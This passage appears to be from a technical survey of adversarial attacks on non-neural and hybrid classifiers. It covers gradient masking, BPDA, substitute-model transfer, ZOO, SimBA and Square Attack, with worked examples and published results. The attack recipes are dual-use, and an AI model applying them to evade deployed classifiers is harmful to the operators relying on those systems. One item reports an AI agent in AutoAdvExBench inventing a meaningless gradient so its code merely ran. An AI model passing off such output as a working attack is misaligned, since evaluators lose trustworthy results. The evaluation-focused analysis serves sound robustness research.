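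0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.48

This result changes smoothly with each probability. If the probability that the first digit is a 1 rises by 0.01 and the others stay the same, the result rises by 0.006. The chain rule can then carry the derivative back through the network to the pixels.

Scallop, a programming language for such models, works this way. To save computing time it keeps only the k likeliest combinations, so with k = 1 only the middle product, 0.42, would remain. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, ran PGD on Scallop models with white-box access that included the program. They compared each model with an ordinary network that had the same or similar image or sound layers. Their success rate is the accuracy lost as a share of clean accuracy, and the ranges below cover different values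 of k:

| Task | L∞ limit | Network: accuracy | Network: attack success | Scallop: accuracy | Scallop: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 digits | 0.03 | 98.4% | 8.0% | 98.6% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 0.03 | 28.3% | 99.1% | 96.3–96.8% | 10.4–11.3% |
| Number of 3s and 4s in 5 images | 0.03 | 97.5% | 31.4% | 98.1–98.5% | 7.1–9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 77.2% | 97.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 94.3–97.3% |
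| Leaf identification | 0.007 | 86.3% | 60.0% | 80.9–85.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Pathfinder (dots and paths) | 0.03 | 72.6% | 71.3% | 72.7–73.4% | 97.1–99.0% |
| Spoken words | 0.001 | 86.2% | 66.4% | 84.8–87.7% | 81.0–86.9% |

PGD cut the Scallop models' accuracy by more than two thirds on each of the last four tasks. A gradient attack therefore works on these logic hybrids, contrary to the general claim.

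The low success rates on digits are harder to interpret. The ordinary network had barely learned to sum five digits, so the comparison on that task means little. The counting task is a fairer comparison because both models were about 98% accurate, and Scallop still did better. But the perturbation limit of 0.03 is a tenth of what Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. A low success rate under PGD can also come from a poor gradient, and a gradient-free attack on the same models would help rule that out.

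On Pathfinder, the logic did not prevent the network from learning a shortcut. The network was supposed to identify dots and the paths between them, and the program was supposed to infer the answer from those outputs. When Richards and colleagues plotted the outputs, they found that the network instead encoded its answer by switching a single dot output on or off in the same region of every image. An attacker only has to flip that one output, which may explain why PGD did so much better here than on the ordinary network.

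Neural probabilistic circuits have a similar design. A network estimates the probability of each attribute of an image, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign, and a probabilistic circuit (a structure of sums and products that computes probabilities) supplies the chance of each class given the attributes. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, give the prediction for class y as

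P(y | x) = Σ_a [ P(a₁ | x) · P(a₂ | x) · … · P(a_K | x) ] · P(y | a)

where the sum runs over every combination of attributes a. Everything in it is differentiable.

Chen and Zhao nevertheless aimed PGD at the attribute network alone. They searched for a change to the image that made the network misread chosen attributes, then measured the effect on the final class. Assuming the attributes are independent given the image, they prove that the worst-case change in the class probabilities, averaged over inputs, is at most the sum of the corresponding changes for the separate attributes. They take this to mean that the circuit adds no vulnerability of its own.

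Chen and Zhao also propose a modified circuit that pools the probability of attribute combinations close to a class's usual ones, so that one or two misread attributes do little harm. On a task of adding five digits, with PGD aimed at one digit and an L∞ limit of 0.11, the original circuit's accuracy was below 40% and the modified circuit's was above 80%. The choice of data helped, because they allowed only combinations of digits that kept the classes well apart. On traffic signs, attacking one attribute also disturbed the others, and the advantage of both circuits over simpler models faded as the limit grew.

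Since both versions are differentiable, an attacker could instead follow the gradient of the final class score. This might find errors that attacking the attributes misses, so the accuracies above could overstate robustness to an attacker who only wants to change the predicted class.

### Evolved networks

*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) evolves the layers and connections of image networks and trains each candidate's weights by gradient descent. The search favours candidates that do well on both clean images and images altered by FGSM. Valentim and colleagues chose this weak attack because they expected a stronger one to push every candidate's accuracy close to zero, which would leave the search with no basis for choosing between them.

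Their best network had a clean accuracy of 93.47% on CIFAR-10 after longer training. Of the images it classified correctly, it got 47.88% right under FGSM but only 0.13% right under 20 steps of PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The gradient was clearly usable, and an evaluator who stopped at FGSM would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

Valentim and colleagues then retrained the network on adversarial examples and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It kept 40.40% of its correct answers. Two versions of PGD caused nearly all the errors, while the other two attacks, including the gradient-free Square Attack, contributed less than 0.1 percentage points. The test therefore gave no sign that evolving the layout had hidden errors from gradient attacks.

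### Evolved formulas and programs

Genetic programming can evolve the calculation a classifier performs. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023) includes classification by symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Whether the resulting formula has a usable gradient depends on its operators, so two runs on the same data may differ in whether they produce one that does.

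Consider a classifier that answers "positive" when its formula is above zero, and the input (0.5, 0.5):

- The formula x₁x₂ − 0.2 gives 0.05 and has the gradient (0.5, 0.5). FGSM with ε = 0.06 moves the input to (0.44, 0.44), where the formula gives −0.0064. The attack succeeds.
- The program "0.05 if x₁ > 0.45, otherwise −0.2" gives the same value, 0.05. Its gradient is (0, 0), so FGSM fails as it does on a sum of thresholds.
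- The formula 0.1x₂ + 0.3·[x₁ > 0.45] − 0.2 gives 0.15 and has the gradient (0, 0.1). FGSM lowers x₂ by 0.06, which reduces the score by only 0.006. Lowering x₁ by 0.05 would have reduced it by 0.3 and changed the class.

The last formula is the most likely to mislead an evaluator because its gradient is nonzero and the software runs normally, but the gradient covers only the less important feature. Operators such as maximum and absolute value produce only kinks, while comparisons, if-statements and rounding produce jumps.

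Adversarial tests of evolved programs are rare. *A Deep Genetic Programming based Methodology for Art Media Classification* (Olague, Ibarra-Vázquez and colleagues, 2020) tests Brain Programming, which evolves operators that filter an image for colour, shape, orientation and intensity. Brain Programming then blurs the filtered images at several scales, keeps the highest values and passes them to a support vector machine. Olague and colleagues used FGSM on AlexNet, an older neural network, to make adversarial images and tested both models on them. They report that Brain Programming kept its performance and call it robust.

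That conclusion is too strong to draw from a transfer attack. The search for adversarial images exploited AlexNet's weaknesses and never used the evolved model. The blurring is smooth and keeping the highest values adds only kinks, so if the evolved operators are also smooth, an attacker could probably run PGD on Brain Programming directly, which Olague and colleagues did not try.

### Evolved rule sets

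Learning classifier systems evolve a population of rules. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) describes XCS, a well-known example in which each rule has a condition, an action (here a class) and a predicted payoff. To classify an input, XCS finds the rules whose conditions match, combines their predicted payoffs into a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If the conditions are ranges of feature values and the payoffs are fixed numbers, the scores are constant wherever the same rules match, much as in a tree ensemble.

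XCSF, an extension of XCS, lets each rule compute its payoff from the input, so the score can vary with the input even where the same rules match. In *Deep Learning with a Classifier System* (2021), each condition is a neural network with one output, which the system reduces to "match" or "no match". An attacker can compute a gradient through the payoffs but not through the matching decision, so following that gradient will miss errors that occur when a different set of rules matches.

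There seems to be no published adversarial test of a learning classifier system. Research combining evolution and adversarial attacks has mostly used evolution as a tool rather than attacking evolved classifiers. The survey by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, covers the use of evolution to attack, defend and update AI systems, but does not include evolved programs among its categories of target.

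### Where the gradient breaks in a hybrid

For a hybrid, the position of the non-differentiable part decides how much of the gradient is left.

If the non-differentiable step comes before the network, no gradient reaches the raw input. This happens when a thermometer encoding is placed in front of an ordinary network. Coutinho and colleagues note that researchers have proposed this encoding as a defence because it can disrupt gradients. But the network still has a gradient with respect to the encoded bits, so an attacker can use that gradient to decide which bits to change, then move the raw features just far enough to cross the matching thresholds.

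If it is inside the network, it blocks only the paths that pass through it. Any partial gradient that remains poses the same danger as the one in the last of the three formulas above.

A hybrid classifier leaves the attacker the most usable gradient when its non-differentiable part comes after the network. Suppose a network turns an image into a feature h with a value of 0.55, and a decision tree then tests whether h is above 0.60. The derivative of h with respect to some pixel is 2, but the derivative of the tree's output is zero, so PGD on the whole classifier makes no progress. PGD on h alone raises the pixel by slightly more than 0.025, which pushes h above 0.60.

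Chen and Zhao's attack has this form because it uses only the gradients of the attribute network, so it would run unchanged if a list of rules replaced the circuit. The attacker needs white-box access to the features and some idea of which way to push them. That direction is easy to find with one threshold and much harder with a large random forest, which at least one published defence combines with a network.

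Training such a hybrid can still involve gradients. Richards and colleagues describe REINFORCE, a method that samples the network's outputs, runs the program on them and rewards the samples that lead to the right answer. This method can train a network that feeds into any program, but the derivative of the program's final answer will still be zero or undefined.

### Gradients and outputs by family

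In this table, "gradient" means the exact derivative of the deployed model's score with respect to its original input. The last column lists the outputs a black-box attack could read if the operator exposes them.

| Classifier | Does a gradient exist? | Is it useful to an attacker? | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine | No, inputs are true/false | No, but a product formula gives the exact effect of single flips | Vote total for each output; label |
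| Logic gate network, discrete | No, inputs are true/false | No, but the soft network can serve as a substitute | Count of ones for each class; label |
| WiSARD | Zero except at thresholds | No | Count of recognised groups for each class; label |
| Scallop model | Yes | Yes, though low success on digit tasks needs a second kind of attack | Probability of each answer; intermediate facts |
| Neural probabilistic circuit | Yes | Yes | Class and attribute probabilities |
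| Evolved neural network | Yes, with ordinary layers | Yes | Class probabilities |
| Evolved formula, smooth operators | Yes | Usually | Numerical score; label |
| Evolved program with comparisons or if-statements | Zero or partial | No, or misleading | Numerical score, sometimes with few values; label |
| XCS with fixed payoffs | Zero except where the matching rules change | No | Predicted payoff for each class; label |
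| XCSF | Partial | Only while the same rules match | Predicted payoff for each class; label |
| Thresholds before a network | Zero except at thresholds | Only the derivative with respect to the encoded bits | Class probabilities |
| Step functions inside a network | Zero or partial | Depends on the paths around them | Class probabilities |
| Trees or rules after a network | Zero except where a test changes | Only the derivatives of the network's features | Vote shares or leaf scores for trees; often only a label for rules |

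## Why a missing gradient does not make a classifier robust

The three-threshold classifier has a gradient of (0, 0) at both (0.45, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.45), but under L∞ the nearest error is 0.05 away from the first input and 0.45 away from the second. FGSM returns both inputs unchanged, so an evaluator cannot tell from its failure which one is fragile. Many published defences for neural networks nevertheless relied on such failures as evidence of robustness, and most of what researchers know about this mistake comes from breaking those defences.

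### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for techniques that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example was replacing a neural network with a non-standard classifier, nearest neighbours, which labels an input by the classes of the most similar training examples. According to the paper, such models often remain vulnerable to adversarial examples made on a smooth version of the same model, as earlier work had shown for nearest neighbours.

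*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, and describes three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness to classification, for instance by randomly resizing each image, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, often in defences that run a network repeatedly and feed each output back in, because the chain rule multiplies many slopes together. A hundred slopes of 0.5 give a product of about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred slopes of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷.

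Trees, rules and logic gates have shattered gradients. A random forest is random only during training, so its gradient is not stochastic.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table shows some of the results, all for an L∞ limit of 0.031. Adversarial training here means training on adversarial examples.

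| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Thresholds | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Thresholds | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a more probable one nearby | Long computation | 46% | 9% |

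Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same limit, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, but in the designers' own results, the white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered it to 67%.

The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below the level its designers had claimed.

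### Warning signs, and what evaluators have asked for since

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a gradient attack with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
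- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

The three-threshold classifier shows most of them. At (0.45, 0.45), FGSM fails however high the limit is, while random sampling soon finds an error. But PGD also fails when it starts from the original input, so comparing a one-step attack with an iterative one would reveal nothing. That comparison can also raise a false alarm, as it did when Rajhans and Khawarev used too small a step size for PGD.

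Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned such lessons into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They ask for at least one gradient-free attack, one attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, and a transfer attack from a similar model. They also recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes per input and checking that doubling the number of iterations does not find more errors. An input should count as robust only if every attack failed on it. If one attack breaks 40 of 100 inputs and another breaks 30, including 20 that the first also broke, together they break 50. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%, although neither attack alone brings it below 60%. They stress that passing every check does not prove a defence sound.

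*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, and names gradient masking and obfuscation as the most common reasons for wrong claims of robustness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number of broken defences at over 50.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can break such defences. Making the defended model differentiable is often the hardest step. The best agent of early 2025 did this for 22 of 51 implementations and got PGD working on 11. In one case it made up a gradient, the sum of the pixels, for a non-differentiable operation, and the program ran normally but produced a useless direction.

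An attack can also fail because of its code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of any tested attack. On CIFAR-10, the same improved version of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran automated checks for known attack failures before trusting their PGD results.

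Work from 2026 follows much the same rules. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it for signs of obfuscated gradients. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) is closer to the problem of non-standard classifiers because its network is partly discrete. It attacks the network through a smooth version of it, adds the gradient-free Square Attack, and reports the lowest accuracy that any attack produced. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds that no single procedure yet handles deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems together.

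### Running the real model forwards and a stand-in backwards

Athalye and colleagues' answer to shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works like this:

1. Run the real classifier on the current input, including the non-differentiable part, and keep the values it computes.
2. Work backwards through the classifier with the chain rule, as usual. At the non-differentiable part, use the derivative of a smooth stand-in.
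3. Move the input in the resulting direction, bring it back within the limit if necessary, and return to step 1.

For example, suppose the logistic classifier from earlier, with the score z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, has a filter in front of it that rounds each feature to the nearest quarter. The input is again (0.7, 0.6), in class A, and the limit is 0.15. The filter turns the input into (0.75, 0.5), which gives a score of 0.5 and the answer A. The true gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the input unchanged.

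BPDA can use the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, as the stand-in. Its slope is 1, so the attacker simply takes the logistic classifier's gradient at the rounded point, (−0.755, 0.378), and applies it to the original input. With steps of 0.05:

| Step | Input | After rounding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.70, 0.60) | (0.75, 0.50) | 0.50 | A |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.65) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.25 | A |
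| 2 | (0.60, 0.70) | (0.50, 0.75) | −0.25 | B |

The filter gave no protection here. It only hid the direction of the error.

The forward pass has to use the real classifier because an input that causes an error on the stand-in may not cause one on the classifier. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another.

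BPDA works as long as the stand-in resembles the part it replaces. The identity function is often a good stand-in for a preprocessing filter, because the filter's output has to stay close to its input for the network to still recognise ordinary images. Athalye and colleagues used the identity function to defeat JPEG compression and a filter that reduces the number of colour levels. For thermometer encoding, which turns one number into several bits, they replaced each threshold with a ramp.

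A random forest on top of a network takes in hundreds or thousands of features and returns a few vote shares, so the identity function cannot replace it. An attacker could soften each test in each tree into a sigmoid, but would then have to choose how steep to make it. Suppose a test asks whether a feature h is above 0.60, and h is 0.55. The real test gives 0. A gentle sigmoid, of width 0.1, has a slope of 2.35, which an attacker can follow, but it gives 0.38, which is a poor approximation. A steep one, of width 0.005, gives 0.00005, which is almost right, but its slope is only 0.009 and shrinks rapidly as h moves further from the threshold. With hundreds of trees, each many tests deep, gentle sigmoids may produce a classifier that behaves differently from the forest, while steep ones may leave almost no gradient to follow.

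The attacker could instead train a small network to imitate the forest's votes and use it for BPDA. This might work well, but it isn't guaranteed to. Croce and colleagues object that BPDA is hard to standardise, which is one reason RobustBench excluded models with zero gradients. When BPDA fails on a forest, the reason may be that the network is a poor approximation, not that the forest is robust.

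### Substitute models and transfer attacks

A substitute model replaces the whole classifier, so the attacker doesn't need to know what is inside the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* trains one from labels alone:

1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as 100 images, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a differentiable model on those labels.
3. Make a new image from each old one by taking a small step along the sign of the substitute's gradient for the target's label. Ask the target to label the new images too.
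4. Retrain the substitute and repeat. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds.
5. Run FGSM or another gradient attack on the substitute and submit the results to the target.

Only the substitute has to be differentiable. The attack used 800 queries, a logistic regression substitute and an L∞ limit of 0.3. It made a digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the altered images, and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which helps explain the higher figure. Google had not disclosed what kind of model it used.

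Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer between five kinds of classifier, all trained on MNIST. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples made on a logistic regression. Depending on the source, its rate ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%, the highest of the five. The neural network's ranged from 0.82% to 38.27%, the lowest. The tree had no usable gradient and was the easiest model to fool by transfer. (It was a single tree, and the changes were large, at 0.25 per pixel for the logistic regression, so a forest might do better.)

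Neural-network substitutes matched only 49–63% of the decision tree's labels on test images, compared with 82–86% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree's non-differentiability may be the reason. But a substitute that matches fewer labels may still produce adversarial examples that transfer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* compared several substitutes for a neural network and found no strong correlation between a substitute's accuracy and its transfer rate.

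A successful transfer attack proves that the target makes an error within the perturbation limit, but a failed one, as with Brain Programming, proves very little because the examples were built to fool a different model. In one experiment in the same paper, a network was trained on FGSM examples with a limit of 0.3 and then attacked with a limit of 0.4. Examples from a substitute fooled it 10.30% of the time, and FGSM on the network itself fooled it 29.56% of the time. An evaluator who ran only the transfer attack would have found about a third as many errors.

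When the perturbation limit was 0.15 in training and 0.3 in the attack, FGSM applied directly to the network succeeded on 10.12% of images, while the attack through a substitute model succeeded on 38.54%. The direct attack did worse because training had masked the network's gradient.

The transfer rate also depends on how the attack is carried out. Tripling the step used to create new training images for the substitute cut the transfer rate from 22.35% to 10.82% against the same target, at a limit of 0.25. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommend using a source model as similar as possible to the target, and adversarial examples that the source misclassifies with high confidence. For example, Papernot and colleagues found nearest-neighbour classifiers fairly resistant to examples from other kinds of classifier, but examples from a smoothed nearest-neighbour model do transfer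 to them.

For a quantized network, which rounds its internal values to save memory, the obvious source model for a transfer attack is the full-precision version. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that attacks transferred from such smooth models are often more successful against quantized networks than against unquantized ones. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), a method for attacking defences with obfuscated gradients, matches the target more closely by training a substitute on the target's raw scores as well as its labels.

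Mahmood and colleagues used a variant in which the attacker has some of the original training data and uses the target to relabel it. They tested nine defences with this and other black-box attacks. Seven improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

### A neural network with a random forest on top

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a hybrid classifier specifically to have no gradient. They trained an ordinary image network, discarded its last few layers, and trained a random forest on the features from the remaining layers. The derivative of the forest's votes with respect to the pixels is zero except at the trees' thresholds, as in any hybrid that puts trees after a network.

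Ding and colleagues compared three hybrids with the networks they came from. Their main gradient attack was one by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest successful change under L2. In each cell below, the original network comes first and the hybrid second:

| | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Small network, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.4% / 82.7% | 93.5% / 90.6% | 99.2% / 98.4% |
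| Success of the gradient attack, run directly | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Success of the same attack, transferred from the original network | – / 4.8% | – / 9.7% | – / 4.4% |
| Success of ZOO | 89.7% / 5.4% | 86.8% / 3.6% | 98.9% / 0.9% |
| Success of FGSM on a substitute (limits 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4) | 47.2% / 44.9% | 70.3% / 69.7% | 45.7% / 43.1% |

The table does not support Ding and colleagues' claim that the hybrid completely defends against white-box attacks, or their claim that it is "quite resistant" to black-box ones.

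The result in the second row is 0% because the attack had no gradient to follow. It would be 0% for any forest, no matter how close the nearest misclassified input was.

The transfer attack could at least run, but its settings were weak. Ding and colleagues set its confidence margin to zero, so its examples only just crossed the original network's boundary, and a slightly different classifier could easily classify them correctly. They also counted a success only when the hybrid predicted the wrong class the attacker had chosen, so they left out every other error.

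ZOO estimates slopes by comparing scores at nearby inputs, so it fails when the score is flat for much the same reason that PGD does. Ding and colleagues ran it for ten times as many iterations on the CIFAR-10 hybrids as on the original networks, but more comparisons do not help much if most of them show no difference.

Ding and colleagues also tried the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's labels and so needs no gradient. It starts from an image that the classifier already puts in the wrong class and moves it towards the original, so its success is measured by the final distance between the two. The average L2 distance was 5.87 for the AlexNet hybrid against 4.58 for AlexNet, and 5.74 for the VGG-16 hybrid against 5.66 for VGG-16. On MNIST it was 11.1 for the hybrid and 16.6 for the original network, which makes the hybrid look less robust. But they ran the attack on only 100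 images, for at most 100 steps, with five trial changes per step. According to the 2019 checklist, black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries, so these distances are probably far above the minimum for both kinds of model.

The substitute attack is the most informative of the tests because it takes its gradient from a separate model, so it works the same way on the network and the hybrid. It succeeded almost equally on both. At the more usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.03, it did slightly better on the AlexNet hybrid (19.8%) than on AlexNet (19.2%). The CIFAR-10 substitutes were only 40–46% accurate, so a better substitute might have found many more errors in either classifier.

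Another of Ding and colleagues' experiments suggests that the missing gradient was not what stopped the transferred examples. When they attached the forest near the end of the network instead of earlier, the transfer rate rose from 4.8% to 36.9% for AlexNet and from 9.7% to 57.3% for VGG-16. The forest has no gradient in either position, but the attack alters the features less before they reach the earlier one. In AlexNet, the change amounted to 17% of the features' size after the fifth activation layer and 43% after the sixth. The attack was also designed against the layers above the earlier position.

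Ding and colleagues did not try BPDA, although the layers they discarded are a plausible substitute for the hybrid's forest because they take the same features and also return class scores. An attacker could use the forest for the forward pass and those layers for the backward pass, continuing past the original network's boundary until the forest made an error. PGD could also push the features directly towards those of another class. Ding and colleagues mention Kantchelian and colleagues' solver attack on trees but set it aside because it handles regression trees, whereas the hybrids use classification trees. Until someone runs stronger attacks, the robust accuracy of these hybrids is unknown.

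### Hidden gradients and absent gradients

Ding and colleagues distinguish their hybrid from defences that hide a gradient, since a forest has none to hide. The difference matters in practice because a network behind a filter still has its gradient. An attacker can use that gradient as a stand-in, and an evaluator can compare the defended system with the undefended network. A bank's random forest for loan applications has no underlying differentiable model to use in these ways. Nobody chose the forest to frustrate attackers, and an evaluator has no reason to suspect its designers of concealing anything.

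Some warning signs also mean less for such a classifier. A black-box attack that beats PGD suggests a problem with the gradient on an ordinary network, but is normal on a forest. Other checks still apply: errors should become more common as the perturbation limit rises, and doubling the number of queries should not reveal many more errors.

In both cases, a failed gradient attack does not show that the classifier is robust. The distance to the nearest error depends on where the labels change, and a zero gradient gives no information about that. A zero gradient does not show that the classifier is fragile either, as the input (0.05, 0.45) illustrates.

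Croce and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness solely by having zero gradients. They were writing about image classifiers, and their remark is not enough to determine how robust a particular forest or rule list is. Measuring its robustness requires an exact solver or an attack that can cross flat regions.

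## Black-box attacks that use the classifier's scores

An attacker can use the classifier's scores to tell whether a change to the input has brought the classifier closer to an error, even when the label stays the same. Gradient-estimating attacks approximate the gradient from the scores, and direct search attacks use the scores to decide which changes to keep. Both work well on neural networks, but on tree ensembles they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model's robustness.

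### ZOO and finite differences

ZOO is short for zeroth order optimization, which means optimization that uses only a function's values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, start from Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack and replace each derivative with a finite difference:

ĝᵢ = ( q(x + h·eᵢ) − q(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here q is the quantity the attack tries to lower, eᵢ is a change of 1 in feature i alone, and h is a small step, which they set to 0.0001. For an untargeted attack, q adds the squared L2 size of the change to a penalty that stays positive while the original class leads. The penalty compares the logarithms of the class scores, because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class. (On a random forest whose trees all agree, the other classes score exactly 0 and the logarithm is minus infinity, so an evaluator would have to adjust the penalty.)

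Each derivative costs two queries. An image for Inception-v3, a large image network, has 268,203 numbers, so a single full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids this by updating features separately:

1. Pick a feature at random.
2. Query the classifier with that feature raised by h and then lowered by h, and compute ĝᵢ.
3. Move the feature in the direction that should lower q, by an amount that also depends on earlier estimates for it.
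4. Repeat until q stops falling.

The program handles 128 features at a time. For large images, it first searches for a coarse 32-by-32 pattern and enlarges it to fit the image. It later concentrates on the regions where the pattern has changed most.

Chen and colleagues found that ZOO was about as effective on neural networks as the gradient attack it imitates. They say it could in principle attack any classifier that returns scores, but they tested it only on neural networks. The proofs that such methods converge assume a smooth function, and a tree ensemble's score is not smooth.

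### The same estimate on a step function

The three-threshold classifier from earlier has a score of −0.3 at (0.45, 0.45), and the score has to rise above zero to change the class. The simplest estimate of the slope in x₁ raises x₁ by a step and divides the change in score by the step:

| Step in x₁ | Score after the step | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.3 | 0 |
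| 0.10 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The true derivative is zero, so none of the positive figures is a slope in the usual sense. Each one means only that x₁ crossed at least one threshold within the step and that the score went up. With a step of 0.10, ZOO's two-sided formula gives 3 instead of 6, because lowering x₁ to 0.35 does not change the score. An attack could still follow the sign, which is the same, but it has little need to because the query at x₁ = 0.55 has already changed the class.

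With ZOO's own step of 0.0001, both estimates are zero and the attack gets no guidance, just like FGSM. A black-box attack that uses no derivatives can therefore fail for the same reason as a gradient attack. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about networks behind a staircase function, such as a filter that reduces an image's colour depth. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from nearby inputs, and a small change to the input is unlikely to change the output.

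If a feature's thresholds are 0.1 apart, two queries 0.0002 apart fall on opposite sides of a threshold about once in 500 tries. When they do, a jump of 0.6 in the score gives an estimated slope of 3,000. A wider step crosses thresholds more often but makes the estimate less accurate on a smooth model, so the best step size is likely to differ between a network and a forest.

### Direct search: SimBA and Square Attack

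Suppose the attacker changes both features of (0.45, 0.45) at once, each by +0.10 or −0.10 at random. Of the four possible results, only the two that raise x₁ to 0.55 change the class, so each try succeeds half the time, and five independent tries all fail only once in 32. A uniformly random start within the same limit succeeded only a quarter of the time, because many of those starts raised x₁ too little to reach the threshold.

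SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, changes one thing at a time:

1. Choose a set of directions at right angles to one another, such as the individual pixels, and a step size ε.
2. Pick an unused direction at random and add a step of ε along it.
3. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change. Otherwise try subtracting the step, and keep that if it helps.
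4. If neither helps, discard the direction. Stop when the label changes or the queries run out.

Because the directions are at right angles, T kept steps of size ε produce a change with an L2 size of exactly √T · ε. For example, 100 steps of 0.2 produce a change of size 2. On ImageNet photographs, the median untargeted attack needed 944 queries when the directions were single pixels and 582 when they were smooth wave patterns.

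On the three-threshold classifier, SimBA with a step of 0.10 needs to try at most three altered inputs. If it picks x₂ first, raising and lowering x₂ both leave the score at −0.3, so it discards both changes, then raises x₁ and succeeds. But with a step of 0.02, all four changes leave the score the same, and SimBA runs out of directions without finding an adversarial example. A direct search can therefore also fail on a flat region if its steps are too short.

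In one of Guo and colleagues' tests on a neural network, either adding or subtracting the step lowered the correct class's probability for 73% of single-pixel directions. With a tree ensemble, most single-feature changes may not cross any threshold, so SimBA could run out of directions after making little progress.

Square Attack changes many features at once. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the L∞ version as follows:

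1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image. Each stripe changes each colour by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, reset all of its pixels to the original value plus ε or all of them to the original value minus ε, again at random.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new image only if the correct class's lead over the best rival has shrunk.
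4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on, and stop at the first misclassification.

A square that covers 10% of a 32-by-32 image is about 10 pixels on each side. With 10,000 queries available, the attack halves the percentage of the image that a square covers eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000.

Square Attack keeps almost every pixel at the full ε from its original value, so it never makes the tiny changes that make ZOO fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues also say that gradient masking affects black-box attacks based on finite differences. Against three ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier L∞ attack.

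Its design suits image networks better than other classifiers. The squares work well against convolutional networks, which process small square patches of an image. But neighbouring columns in a table of loan applications usually have no special relationship, so there the attack amounts to resetting random groups of features. The proof that a variant of the attack converges assumes a smooth loss, so it doesn't apply to a forest. The attack also rejects any change that leaves the score the same, so it can't cross a flat region in several moves and has to find a single reset that improves the score.

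### Evolutionary search

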